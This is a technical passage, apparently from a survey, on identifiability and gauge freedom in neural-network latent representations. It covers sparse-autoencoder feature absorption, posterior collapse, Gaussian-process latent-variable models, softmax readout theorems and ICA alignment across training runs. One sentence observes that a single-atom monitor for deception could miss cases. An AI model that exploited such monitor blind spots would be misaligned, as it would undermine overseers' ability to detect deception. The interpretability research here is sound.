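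The weekday circle may not be continuous, however. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved an early-layer activation of Llama-3.1-8B around the circle in equal steps. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Mentioning a time of day shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it by similar amounts, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Bhalla and colleagues had seen smooth changes when they steered between days at a later layer, and Gupta and colleagues also found a smoother response late in the network. If the early layers hold seven separate states, one atom per day would describe them well rather than break up a circle. The chart problem would remain for factors that vary continuously around a loop, such as hue.

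### Feature absorption

An atom can also seem to represent a feature yet fail to activate on some inputs that have it. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and trace it to hierarchical features. For example, every occurrence of the token "short" also has the feature "starts with S".

They demonstrated it with four artificial features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four. They then changed the data so that feature 1 (present in 5% of inputs) occurred only with feature 0 (present in 25%). After this change, the atom for feature 0 stayed inactive whenever feature 1 was present, and the atom for feature 1 pointed in the combined direction of both features.

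The algebra shows how this happens. Let f₀ and f₁ be the strengths of the two features, and d₀ and d₁ their directions. Then

f₀d₀ + f₁d₁ = (f₀ − f₁)d₀ + f₁(d₀ + d₁)

The right-hand side is an invertible linear change of the code, and the reconstruction stays perfect. With atoms of length 1, the average combined size of the two coefficients falls from 0.30 to 0.27. The training objective penalizes that size, so the new code has a lower loss and the difference between the two codes is not gauge freedom. The sparsity penalty removes this ambiguity, but it selects a code in which no single coefficient tracks feature 0.

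The same thing happens in language models. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one atom detected tokens starting with "S" fairly well but was inactive on "short". An atom specific to that word was active instead, and it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general atom normally did. Switching off the word-specific atom strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from that atom, switching it off had no significant effect.

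They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, since it counts only cases where the general atom is completely inactive and one other atom dominates. Monitoring a network for deception with a single atom could therefore miss cases without warning, and switching off a general atom to remove a concept could leave part of the concept in place.

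### Posterior collapse

A latent variable can also stop carrying information. In an SAE, this happens when an atom is dead, meaning that it is almost never active. Barez and colleagues report that dead atoms can make up 10–50% of a poorly tuned dictionary. In a VAE, it happens through posterior collapse, when the distribution of the latent variables given a data point (the posterior) equals the prior, so the latent variables carry no information about that data point.

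Suppose one unit's activation x is standard normal. Two models, with a standard normal latent variable z and independent standard normal noise ε, fit it exactly:

Model A: x = 0.8z + 0.6ε  
Model B: x = ε

For x = 2, z has a posterior mean of 1.6 and a variance of 0.36 in model A. In model B, it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every activation. Any label for z in model B would be meaningless, and steering along z would change nothing.

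*Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (Wang, Blei and Cunningham, 2021) proves that, for fitted parameters θ and a given data set x, the posterior collapses, meaning it equals the prior, if and only if the likelihood p(x | z; θ) is the same for every value of z. The proof uses Bayes' rule, by which the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. If the likelihood is constant in z, the posterior is proportional to the prior, and since both are probability distributions, they are equal. Conversely, if the posterior equals the prior, the likelihood cannot vary with z.

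Wang and colleagues call a latent variable with a constant likelihood non-identifiable. This differs from freedom up to reparameterisation, as the two conditions make clear:

Collapse: p(x | z; θ) = p(x | z′; θ) for all z and z′  
Reparameterisation: p(x | z; θ) = p(x | h(z); θ′) for all z

A collapse gives different latent values the same likelihood under one decoder, whereas a reparameterisation relates two decoders that give the same likelihood to matching latent values. Each latent variable can still be fully informative after a reparameterisation. The sentiment and formality model, for example, can rotate freely without collapsing. No invertible map turns model A into model B, and the earlier derivation of gauge freedom excluded such pairs by requiring injective decoders and the same noise.

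Collapse can occur even when the data contain the structure that the latent variable is meant to capture. Wang and colleagues describe a model with two clusters and a flexible decoder, fitted to data that come from two clusters. In one best-fitting solution, each fitted cluster matches a real one. In another that fits equally well, each fitted cluster reproduces the whole data set, so every data point has an even chance of belonging to either. If the data have only one cluster, collapse is correct, because there is no second cluster to label. Gaussian-process latent-variable models, whose decoder is a random function, can likewise prune unneeded dimensions.

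To prevent collapse, Wang and colleagues restrict the decoder so that different latent values always give different distributions of the data. They acknowledge that the model as a whole may still not be identifiable, so its informative axes can remain arbitrary. Their theorem also covers only the exact posterior, and the approximation from a VAE's encoder can collapse even when the exact posterior does not.

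| Failure | Transformation responsible | Gauge freedom in the strict sense? | Observable symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Orthogonal map that mixes several axes | Yes, if it preserves the prior and the decoder can absorb it | Linear R² stays at 1 while the MCC falls |
| Rescaling | Monotone function of one coordinate | Yes, unless the prior or a constraint on the decoder fixes the scale | Order is preserved, but equal steps have unequal effects |
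| Splitting, same number of latent variables | Invertible map that sends one factor to several coordinates | Yes, on the same conditions as rotation | Several coordinates respond to one factor |
| Splitting in a larger SAE | None, because the dictionary has grown | No | Several narrow atoms replace a broad one |
| Vanishing, same number of latent variables | Invertible map that leaves a factor without a coordinate of its own | Yes, on the same conditions as rotation | All coordinates together predict the factor, but none does so alone |
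| Feature absorption | Linear change of code that lowers the sparsity penalty | No, because the training objective changes | An atom misses some inputs that fit its label |
| Posterior collapse | None, because the decoder ignores the latent variable | No | The posterior equals the prior, and steering has no effect |

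## The same freedom in Gaussian-process latent-variable models

A flexible neural-network decoder can compensate for a twist of the latent space without lowering the likelihood. A Gaussian-process latent-variable model (GPLVM) also allows curved decoders, but it averages over all of them and gives more weight to smooth ones. A twist therefore lowers the likelihood, while a rotation leaves it unchanged.

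### From probabilistic PCA to the GPLVM

The model starts from probabilistic PCA, a version of PCA with explicit noise. Suppose a layer has D units and a researcher records its activations for N inputs. The N × D matrix X holds the activations, with each column centred on zero, and the N × q matrix Z holds the q latent coordinates of each input. Then

X = ZWᵀ + noise

where W contains the decoder's weights and the noise is independent and normal with variance σ². Researchers usually fit this model by averaging over the latent vectors, under a standard normal prior, and choosing the best weights. Lawrence (2005), in *Probabilistic Non-linear Principal Component Analysis with Gaussian Process Latent Variable Models*, does the reverse. He gives every weight a standard normal prior, averages over the weights and chooses the best latent vectors.

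This average has a simple form. The activations of one unit across the N inputs are a weighted sum of the columns of Z, plus noise. Because the weights are independent and standard normal, these N values are jointly normal with mean zero and covariance K = ZZᵀ + σ²I. Apart from the noise, the covariance between two inputs is the inner product of their latent vectors. Each unit has its own independent weights, so the log-likelihoods of the D units add up:

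log p(X | Z) = −(D/2) log |K| − ½ tr(K⁻¹XXᵀ) + constant

The best Z consists of the leading principal components of the data, suitably scaled, multiplied by a rotation matrix R. Any rotation works because ZR and Z have the same inner products. Lawrence notes in a footnote to *Gaussian Process Latent Variable Models for Visualisation of High Dimensional Data* that ICA would also need the correct rotation, which this model cannot recover because it does not constrain the orientation of the axes.

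The GPLVM replaces the inner product with another measure of similarity, called a kernel. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(z, z′) = exp(−|z − z′|²/(2ℓ²))

Each unit's response is a draw from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. A unit's responses at nearby latent points have a correlation close to 1, so smooth functions are the most probable. The length-scale ℓ is roughly the distance over which the decoder's output changes appreciably. A constant in front of the kernel sets the typical size of the activations, and is 1 here. K now contains the kernel values, plus σ² on the diagonal, and the formula for the likelihood stays the same.

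### Three points and their distances

The table shows how several changes of chart affect the kernel for three inputs with latent positions A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 2). The twist is the one used earlier, which turns a point at distance r from the origin by an angle of πr²/8.

| Chart | A | B | C | k(A, B) | k(A, C) | k(B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ℓ = 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | 0.607 | 0.135 | 0.082 |
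| Quarter turn and shift, ℓ = 1 | (3, 1) | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | 0.607 | 0.135 | 0.082 |
| Reflection, ℓ = 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, −2) | 0.607 | 0.135 | 0.082 |
| Doubled, ℓ = 2 | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 4) | 0.607 | 0.135 | 0.082 |
| Doubled, ℓ = 1 | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 4) | 0.135 | 0.0003 | 0.00005 |
| Twist, ℓ = 1 | (0, 0) | (0.92, 0.38) | (−2, 0) | 0.607 | 0.135 | 0.013 |

The latent positions affect the likelihood only through K, and K depends only on the distances between points divided by ℓ. Rotating, reflecting or shifting all the points together therefore leaves the likelihood unchanged, and so does rescaling them if ℓ changes by the same factor.

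To address the redundancy of scale, Lawrence subtracts half the sum of the squared latent coordinates from the log-likelihood, which is equivalent to a standard normal prior. The prior also fixes the centre of the latent cloud, but it does not restrict rotation. If the length-scale ℓ is free, however, shrinking the cloud and ℓ together always lowers the penalty. Averaging over the latent positions avoids this, because the prior's standard deviation then sets the unit of length.

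### What a warp costs

The twist changes the distance between B and C, which changes one entry of the kernel matrix. Suppose that the original chart is correct, that there is no noise, and that each unit's response is a draw from the Gaussian process. Then the twisted chart's log-likelihood is lower than the original's by an average of 0.0039 per unit. This difference is tiny, but over 1,000 units it adds up to 3.9, a factor of about 50 in likelihood, even with only three inputs.

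The decoder that compensates for the twist is also continuous, and a Gaussian process with this kernel gives some probability to functions arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a bounded region. The class of decoders can therefore still absorb the twist, but the smoothness prior makes the two decoders unequally probable. A VAE with a sufficiently flexible decoder favors neither unless something in its training does. Sen and colleagues note that retraining a VAE on the same data typically gives quite different latent values.

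A preference for smoothness is still an assumption about the coordinates. If a layer responds abruptly when sentiment crosses a threshold, a chart that stretches the region around the threshold makes the decoder smoother. The likelihood may then be higher for this chart, even though equal steps along its axis don't correspond to equal changes in sentiment.

The fitting procedure can also fail to find the best chart. With a nonlinear kernel there is usually no closed-form solution, and the likelihood can have several local maxima. Lawrence tested the model on the Swiss roll, a rolled-up sheet of points whose true coordinates are known. The model did not recover these coordinates when he started from a PCA solution, but it did when he started from the output of Isomap, which measures distances along the sheet. Runs can therefore disagree because an optimiser stopped at a worse fit, as well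 as because of gauge freedom.

### A separate length-scale for each dimension

Titsias and Lawrence (2010), in *Bayesian Gaussian Process Latent Variable Model*, give each latent dimension its own length-scale:

k(z, z′) = exp(−½ Σⱼ (zⱼ − z′ⱼ)²/ℓⱼ²)

This formula seems to tie the model to its axes, but the likelihood still permits a rotation. Dividing each coordinate by its length-scale gives new coordinates wⱼ = zⱼ/ℓⱼ, in which the kernel again depends only on ordinary distance. Any rotation of w therefore leaves K unchanged. Suppose ℓ₁ = 1 and ℓ₂ = 2. Rotating w by 45 degrees and converting back to the original units gives

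z₁* = (z₁ − z₂/2)/√2  
z₂* = (2z₁ + z₂)/√2

Each new coordinate mixes both old ones, yet the likelihood is the same with the same two length-scales.

The prior rules this out. If z₁ and z₂ are independent and standard normal, the new coordinates have variances of 0.625 and 2.5 and a correlation of 0.6. Rescaling each coordinate separately, with matching changes to the length-scales, could restore the variances to 1 but would not remove the correlation. If all the length-scales differ, the only changes left are flipping the sign of an axis and reordering the axes together with their length-scales. If two length-scales are equal, rotating w in the plane of the two corresponding axes also rotates z, which the prior permits.

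When two length-scales are nearly equal, the axes are fixed in theory but poorly determined in practice. With length-scales of 1 and 1.1, the same rotation produces a correlation of only 0.095, which could easily arise by chance among a few dozen inputs.

Even well-determined axes need not be the factors behind the activations. The two-unit layer with sentiment and formality is an example. With a linear kernel, the counterpart of a length-scale is a separate prior variance for the weights on each latent dimension. When those variances take their best values, the prior density of the weights in a two-unit layer is inversely proportional to S₁S₂, where Sⱼ is the sum of the squared weights on dimension j. This product is 5 × 5 = 25 for sentiment and formality and 9 × 1 = 9 for the mixtures u and v, so the prior density is 2.8 times as high for the mixtures. With separate variances, the density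 is highest for charts in which one axis has as much influence as possible and the others as little as possible. PCA gives u and v for a similar reason.

### How length-scales prune dimensions

As ℓⱼ grows, differences along dimension j affect the kernel less. The limit is posterior collapse, which here removes dimensions the model does not need.

Titsias and Lawrence average over the latent positions approximately, by maximising a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The bound is a measure of fit minus a penalty for the distance between the approximate posterior and the prior. If a dimension contributes nothing to the fit, its approximate posterior can match the prior, so it adds no penalty.

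They applied the method to 1,000 simulated measurements of oil flow in a pipeline, each with 12 features, and allowed ten latent dimensions, of which the method switched off seven. When they plotted the measurements in the two most influential dimensions, 3 had a nearest neighbour with a different type of flow, compared with 26 for an ordinary GPLVM with two latent dimensions. On video frames of a face, many length-scales became long but not infinite.

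Such intermediate cases require a threshold, which researchers usually choose by hand. Dai, Hensman and Lawrence (2015) point out in *Spike and Slab Gaussian Process Latent Variable Models* that a long length-scale can mean either that the dimension is nearly irrelevant or that the decoder varies very smoothly along it. For example, with ℓ = 10, moving from −2 to 2 along a dimension still changes a unit's response by about 0.39 times its overall standard deviation, and the change is nearly linear.

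Their alternative multiplies each latent coordinate by a switch that is either 0 or 1, and infers the probability that the switch is on. In one test, they mixed a sine wave and a cosine wave into 12 observed variables and gave the model five latent dimensions, two of which recovered the waves. The test is better evidence about the number of dimensions than about the orientation of the axes, because rotating a sine and a cosine gives the same two waves with a shifted phase.

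### Fixing the rotation by convention

Rotational freedom also makes it hard to express uncertainty about the latent positions. Researchers often do this by sampling many plausible fits and averaging them. But if two samples differ by a half-turn about the origin, each point's two positions average to the origin, and the mean contains no information about where the points lie.

Nirwan and Bertschinger (2019), in *Rotation Invariant Householder Parameterization for Bayesian PCA*, remove the rotation before sampling. Any weight matrix has the form W = UΣVᵀ, where U has orthonormal columns, Σ is diagonal, and V is orthogonal. The likelihood of probabilistic PCA depends only on WWᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ, so V can be dropped. Nirwan and Bertschinger build U from a sequence of reflections and choose priors for U and Σ that give WWᵀ the same distribution as under the original prior on W. This leaves the signs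 of the columns free, so they fix the signs after sampling. On a breast-cancer data set with 569 cases and 30 features, four independent sampling runs converged to the same solution.

They then applied the same factorisation to the latent positions of a GPLVM. The rotation disappeared from the samples, but three runs still reached different solutions because the nonlinear model had many local optima. Even when the method works, it fixes the axes by convention, aligning them with the principal axes of the cloud of latent positions. This is useful for comparing runs but gives no reason to name the axes.

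In *Isometric Gaussian Process Latent Variable Model for Dissimilarity Data*, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2021) try to make latent distances meaningful instead. They classify the ordinary GPLVM as preserving neither the distances nor the topology of the data. They fit their model to pairwise distances between observations. The length of a latent path after decoding should match the observed distance for neighbours, but only has to exceed a cutoff for more distant pairs. They compute this length with the pullback metric, which measures movement in latent space by the change it causes in the decoder's output.

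### Circles, labels and covariates

Some latent variables have a known shape. An animal's head direction, for instance, is an angle, so it lies on a circle. In *Manifold GPLVMs for discovering non-Euclidean latent structure in neural data*, Jensen, Kao and colleagues (2020) place the latent variable on a specified manifold, such as a sphere, a torus or a group of rotations, and infer how each neuron responds to it. Their method recovered the expected ring in two circuits known to encode head direction, without using the animals' recorded directions.

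If the latent space is a circle and the kernel depends only on the angle between two points, the only remaining freedom is the choice of zero point and direction. The scale is fixed because a full turn is always 360 degrees. Such a space would suit the weekday circle in language models, but the researcher needs grounds for assuming a circle.

Labels can also guide the latent space, as in Snoek and colleagues (2012). For example, a second Gaussian process can map latent positions to labels, so that the positions must explain both the activations and the labels. This can separate positive from negative sentences, but it does not by itself fix an axis. If the second process also depends only on distances between positions, rotating the whole latent space changes neither likelihood.

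An axis becomes special only if the labels depend on some latent dimensions and not others. For example, if sentiment labels depend on z₁ alone, a rotation that mixes z₁ with another coordinate no longer leaves the model unchanged, though the remaining coordinates can still rotate among themselves. Dai and colleagues use this selective dependence to model several data sets at once, such as images and their accompanying text. Each data set has its own switches, so some latent dimensions are shared and others belong to only one data set.

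A covariate, an observed property such as the length of a sentence, can enter the kernel as an extra input. Its values are known, so no rotation can mix it with the latent coordinates, and the latent coordinates need not account for the variation it explains. A rotation can still mix the latent coordinates with one another. An observed variable can constrain them further if the distribution of the latent coordinates depends on that variable, which is the idea behind identifiability from auxiliary variables.

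### How far the analogy extends to artificial networks

The comparison with other models of activations is exact for a linear decoder with a standard normal prior, where the rotation is the same as in factor analysis. It is weaker for VAEs and fails in several respects for SAEs.

| | GPLVM with one length-scale | VAE with a flexible decoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating all latent coordinates | No effect | No effect under a standard normal prior | Usually destroys sparsity |
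| Smooth warp that preserves the prior | Usually lowers the likelihood | No effect on the fit | The linear decoder cannot absorb it |
| Distance between two codes | Determines how strongly their activations correlate | No fixed relation | Can be large for similar activations |
| Unused latent variable | Needs separate length-scales, one of which becomes very long | Posterior collapse | Dead atom |

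Penalizing the weights of a VAE's decoder can mildly favor smooth decoders. But training a VAE selects one decoder, whereas a GPLVM averages over many, and this averaging penalizes a warp by a definite amount.

One problem for SAEs is that when the dictionary is overcomplete, with more atoms than units, the same activation can have more than one code. With two units and atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), for example, the codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1.41) give the same activation. A researcher can swap one code for the other on a single input without changing the code for any other input, so the swap is not a change of coordinates for the whole latent space. This problem rarely arises in a GPLVM because it normally has far fewer latent dimensions than the layer has units.

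Sparsity also gives the axes a special status that a distance-based kernel does not. A 45-degree rotation turns the code (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71), which has the same length but two active atoms instead of one. An SAE limited to one active atom could not produce the rotated code. Distances between codes are also a poor guide to how similar the activations are. Two atoms of length 1 that are 10 degrees apart give activations that differ by only 0.17, but their codes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), differ by 1.41. The GPLVM's rotational freedom is therefore not evidence that SAE axes are arbitrary in the same way.

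The latent positions also depend on how the units are measured. The GPLVM's likelihood depends on the activations only through XXᵀ, the inner products between inputs, so rotating the activation space doesn't change the latent positions, but stretching it does. Zhang, Schölkopf and Janzing (2010), in *Invariant Gaussian Process Latent Variable Models and Application in Causal Discovery*, explain that the ordinary model assumes independent noise in each observed variable, so a linear transformation of the data can give quite different latent variables. They estimate the full covariance of the noise and place the Gaussian-process prior on a transformed version of the decoder, which makes the latent variables the same after any invertible linear transformation of the data. This matters for a neural network because the next layer can undo such a transformation.

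Computation time and memory limit how much data a GPLVM can handle in practice. In the basic algorithm, each optimisation step inverts an N × N matrix, which takes time proportional to N³. For 100,000 tokens, the matrix would have ten billion entries and occupy 80 gigabytes at double precision. Approximations based on a small set of representative points need much less computation. Titsias and Lawrence used 50 such points for their 1,000 oil-flow measurements. A GPLVM is easier to apply to a small family of related activations, such as those for days or months, than to everything a layer represents.

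## How the training objective reduces the freedom to a linear map

A Gaussian process makes a twisted latent space less probable than the original, but training a network to predict labels can rule out the twist. Here the network is the fitted model, the data are labeled inputs, and the latent coordinates are the activations of the last hidden layer. Two networks that make identical predictions can have different coordinates in that layer, but under mild conditions a linear map relates the two sets.

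### Why a softmax readout permits only linear maps

Let h(x) be the last hidden layer's activation for input x, a vector of D numbers. The readout, the network's final step, has a weight vector u_y for each label y. It turns the scores u_y · h(x) into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(y | x) = exp(u_y · h(x)) / Σₖ exp(u_k · h(x))

The denominator is the same for every label, so it cancels when we compare label y with a reference label 0:

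log [p(y | x) / p(0 | x)] = (u_y − u₀) · h(x)

Suppose a second network, with activations h′ and weights u′, gives the same probabilities for every input. The right-hand sides must then be equal for every label. Pick D labels besides label 0, and write their weight differences as the rows of a matrix M for the first network and M′ for the second. Then M h(x) = M′ h′(x), and if M is invertible,

h(x) = M⁻¹M′ h′(x)

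The same matrix M⁻¹M′ applies to every input, so the relation is linear. M is invertible for some choice of labels if the differences between the labels' readout weights span all D dimensions, which requires at least D + 1 labels.

For example, suppose the activation consists of sentiment z₁ and formality z₂, and three labels have weights (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). An input with sentiment 1 and formality 2 gets probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. A second network could use the coordinates z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ with weights (0, 0), (½, ½) and (½, −½) and make the same predictions. It could not use the twisted coordinates, because no weighted sum of them equals z₁ for every input. Without the third label, only z₁ would affect the predictions, and the second coordinate could be anything.

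The readout replaces the decoder in the earlier derivation of gauge freedom, and a linear readout can absorb only linear maps. The argument uses no prior, so it holds whether or not the coordinates are independent or Gaussian. Much freedom still remains, since the matrix of the linear map has about 16.8 million free entries for a layer with 4,096 units.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma stated this result in 2021 for a family of losses that includes those of image classifiers and next-token predictors. Nelson and colleagues add that the result holds as long as there is a single best set of predictions and training reaches it, even if those predictions differ from the true label probabilities.

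Real networks' predictions are only approximately equal. Nelson and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Nielsen and co-authors that a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, does not guarantee similar last-layer representations. For example, if one network gives a rare token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the difference adds less than 0.00001 to the KL divergence but changes the log-ratio in the derivation by 6.9.

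### From agreement to the true factors

Two networks can agree without either having found the factors behind the data. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) gives conditions under which a network finds them, up to a linear map. In its model, n latent variables z produce the input through a continuous invertible function, and the label probabilities are a softmax of the linear scores W*z. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so Zhou and Klindt first subtract the average row of W* from every row. The rank of the resulting matrix, n′, is the number of independent directions in latent space that affect the labels, which they call the effective dimension.

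The network has a continuous encoder with m output units and a linear readout U, and training reaches the global minimum of the cross-entropy loss on unlimited data. Writing h(z) for the activation that z produces, Theorem 4.1 states that if m ≥ n′, every optimal network satisfies

h(z) = Az + ν(z), with UA = W* and Uν(z) = 0

where A has rank n′. With this many units a network can match the true probabilities exactly, so every optimal network does. The log-ratio argument then applies, with the true latent variables in place of the second network's activations.

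The term ν(z) does not affect the readout. If a layer has three units and the readout uses only two, the third can contain z₁² or any other continuous function of the latent variables without changing the loss. A researcher who fits a latent-variable model to all three units also fits ν(z), although the theorem guarantees nothing about it. Az may also omit any factor that affects no label.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the scores are linear in z, because that assumption defines the true coordinates. If the log-ratios between labels are linear in the cube of sentiment, the network recovers the cube. The training objective therefore measures sentiment on the scale that makes the log-ratios linear, which may differ from the scale a researcher has in mind.

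### Too few units

Theorem 4.2 covers the case m < n′, in which the optimal encoder is nonlinear except in special cases, such as when two labels have identical weights. The theorem assumes that the latent variables have a continuous, positive density on some full-dimensional region, and that this region includes points that a candidate linear encoder maps to zero.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best encoder is linear, h(z) = Az. Since A has fewer rows than columns, it maps at least a line of latent vectors to zero, and at every point on that line the network predicts equal probabilities for all labels. The true probabilities vary along the line, with a different exponential rate for each label. Since the encoder is assumed optimal, no small change to its output at any of these points can lower the loss. This can hold along the whole line only if every label has the same readout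 weights. But then the network predicts equal probabilities for every input, and another linear encoder with a suitable readout has a lower loss.

This theorem concerns recovery of the true factors. The log-ratio argument does not involve those factors, so two networks with too few units can still be linearly related to each other, and share the same distortion, if they make the same predictions and their readouts are diverse enough.

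Zhou and Klindt tested the threshold with eight latent variables, an effective dimension of 8 and 64 labels. They compared a linear encoder to a neural network with three hidden layers, giving each encoder 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 output units. They drew the latent variables from exponential, Gaussian and spherical distributions. With 2, 4 or 6 output units, the neural network's predictions had a lower KL divergence from the true probabilities than the linear encoder's in every setting. With 8 or 10, both encoders had a divergence near zero.

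The more flexible encoder's advantage over the linear one disappeared at eight units. This is more informative than the advantage itself, because a more flexible encoder should do at least as well as a linear one. The advantage also disappeared for points on a sphere, which Theorem 4.2 does not cover because a sphere has no full-dimensional region. However, the encoders received the latent variables directly, so this experiment did not test whether training can undo a nonlinear map. In another experiment, a neural network first mixed five latent variables, and encoders with five units recovered them almost perfectly up to a linear map.

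### Next-token prediction with discrete concepts

The assumption of an invertible map from latent variables to inputs is doubtful for language, because a sentence may leave the writer's tone or intent unclear. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop this assumption. In their model, discrete concepts c generate both a context x and the next token, and the last-layer activation is approximately

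h(x) ≈ A [log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b

The vector in brackets contains the log-probability, given the context, of each combination of concept values. Two binary concepts, such as tense and sentiment, give four entries.

Liu and colleagues assume that the model predicts the next token correctly and that its readout is diverse enough. The approximation also requires that the context and next token together almost determine the concepts, and that the concept probabilities change little when one token replaces another. They consider this last condition plausible because a token usually reflects only a few concepts. But A is built from those same changes, so the tokens must differ enough to be informative without making the error large.

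The result is weaker than recovery up to an invertible linear map. With twenty binary concepts, for example, A has 1,048,576 columns, one for each combination of concept values, so a layer with 4,096 units cannot determine all the log-probabilities. Still, the formula implies that if two contexts differ in one binary concept, their activations differ roughly along a direction specific to that concept. This would explain why researchers can often detect a concept with a linear classifier, or change it by adding a vector to the activation.

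The evidence from real models is indirect. For 27 binary concepts, Liu and colleagues compared the difference between two contrasting activations with the weights of a linear classifier for the same concept. In Llama and Pythia models, each difference aligned much more closely with its own concept's classifier than with the others. This is a weak test because the classifiers learned from the same pairs that defined the differences, and unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are usually almost orthogonal. Liu and colleagues also searched four types of SAE for the feature that best matched each concept. The average correlation between these features and the classifiers' probabilities was below 0.8 for all four types, so a concept that a linear classifier can detect need not have its own SAE feature.

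### More concepts than dimensions

Researchers who train SAEs usually assume that a language model represents more concepts than a layer has units. Theorem 4.2 might seem to rule out a linear representation in that case.

Theorem 4.1 depends on how the number of units compares with n′, which can be much smaller than the number of concepts, so it can apply even when a layer has fewer units than concepts. Suppose a layer has two units, and the label scores depend on three concepts only through the sums z₁ + z₃ and z₂ + z₃. Then n′ is 2, the theorem applies, and the activation is a linear mixture of the two sums. The activation is therefore linear in the concepts, but the map from concepts to activations is not invertible. As with an overcomplete dictionary, different latent vectors, such as (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), give the same activation, so no regression can recover all three concepts.

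If the true next-token probabilities depend on more directions than the layer has units, and the other premises of Theorem 4.2 hold, the best encoder distorts the concepts nonlinearly. We cannot tell from the trained model's outputs alone whether the true probabilities depend on that many directions, because the model's scores never can.

The premise most likely to fail for language is that the latent variables fill a full-dimensional region. If at most 50 of 10,000 concepts are active at once, the latent vectors lie on a collection of 50-dimensional planes, and Theorem 4.2 does not apply. If these sparse vectors span the latent space, the log-ratio argument still implies that no encoder with fewer than n′ units can match the probabilities exactly. The form of the best imperfect encoder remains open, and sparsity does not guarantee that it is linear. Zhou and Klindt also prove that when the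 layer has at least n′ units, sparsity can make the individual concepts recoverable even if they outnumber the units.

Liu and colleagues allow more combinations of concepts than the layer has units, but they assume that the model reproduces the true next-token distribution. This assumption limits the log-ratios between token probabilities to at most as many independent directions as there are units.

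### Earlier layers and the remaining rotation

The log-ratio argument covers only the last hidden layer, because the map from an earlier layer to the output is nonlinear. To extend it, Nelson and colleagues require the rest of the network, g, to be smooth, injective and locally bi-Lipschitz, which means that it roughly preserves distances between nearby activations. For some constant L, the distance between the outputs of two nearby activations must be between 1/(1 + L) and 1 + L times the distance between the activations. The layer's activations must also fill a convex region, and any two training runs that reach the minimum of the loss must give the same outputs.

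One can then go from the first run's activations to the second's by applying g and then the inverse of g′, as in the derivation of gauge freedom. This map changes distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)², and a map that nearly preserves distances is close to a rigid motion. The two runs therefore agree, up to a rotation, reflection and shift, within

ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ

where Δ is the diameter of the latent space and c depends only on its dimension.

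The guarantee is very loose. In three dimensions c is about 18.8, so if g distorts distances by up to 1%, the guarantee allows an error of up to 2.7 times the diameter. Reducing that bound to a tenth of the diameter would require L to be about 0.000014.

Language models pose a further difficulty. Nelson and colleagues treat the last hidden layer as the output, but the last hidden layers of two runs match only up to a linear map, which may stretch distances. Using the log-probabilities as the output would avoid this problem but would require the readout to preserve distances too.

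An experiment by Nelson and colleagues supports the predicted trend. They trained pairs of autoencoders with two latent dimensions on images of handwritten digits and varied how much the decoder could distort distances. With less distortion, the two latent spaces matched better after being aligned by a rigid motion, even when reconstruction was poor. But in the extreme case the network was linear, so good agreement there is expected.

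Making the latent coordinates uncorrelated with unit variance leaves only a rotation undetermined, and ICA fixes that rotation by choosing the axes along which the coordinates are least Gaussian. If a linear map aligns two runs to within ε, then after ICA their coordinates match, except for order and sign, to within Kε + K′ε² for constants K and K′. The coordinates need not be independent, but ICA must have a clear optimum, which it lacks when the coordinates are Gaussian.

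The table adds ICA and three more pairs of models to the earlier comparison of two copies of Pythia-160M. Each score is again the average mismatch as a fraction of the diameter. The masked autoencoders learn to fill in hidden parts of their input, and ResNet-18 is an image classifier. The last column gives ICA's improvement over reordering as a share of the improvement from the best rigid motion.

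| Pair of models | Reordering | ICA, then reordering | Rigid motion with scaling | Linear map | ICA's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 25% |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 59% |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 38% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 40% |

ICA helped in every case without using matched inputs to find the rotation, but it achieved less than half of the possible improvement in three of the four pairs. For the masked autoencoders, a linear map had less than half the error of a rigid motion, so the freedom left in practice was wider than a rotation. The Pythia and ResNet scores come from the last hidden layer, so they do not test the theorem about earlier layers. All the scores were also computed on the models' training data. Because the diameter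 is the largest distance between any two activations, a few outliers can make a mismatch look small.

For ICA to recover the true factors, the factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, the map from factors to data must nearly preserve distances, and the autoencoder must reconstruct its inputs perfectly. Nelson and colleagues tested the method on four image data sets with known factors, scoring how nearly each latent variable encodes a single factor. ICA raised a plain autoencoder's average score from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for a β-VAE, a model designed to separate factors. However, they used the known factors to choose the training settings, which is impossible when the factors are unknown.

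They also applied ICA to a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells, and trained a classifier to detect whether a gene had been altered. On plates held out from the classifier's training, its score for the gene MTOR (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.663 with the original coordinates and 0.690 after decorrelation and rescaling. Adding the ICA rotation raised it to 0.705, while a random rotation lowered it to 0.679. The classifier used decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time, so the choice of axes affected its accuracy.

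## Sparsity, non-negativity and independence

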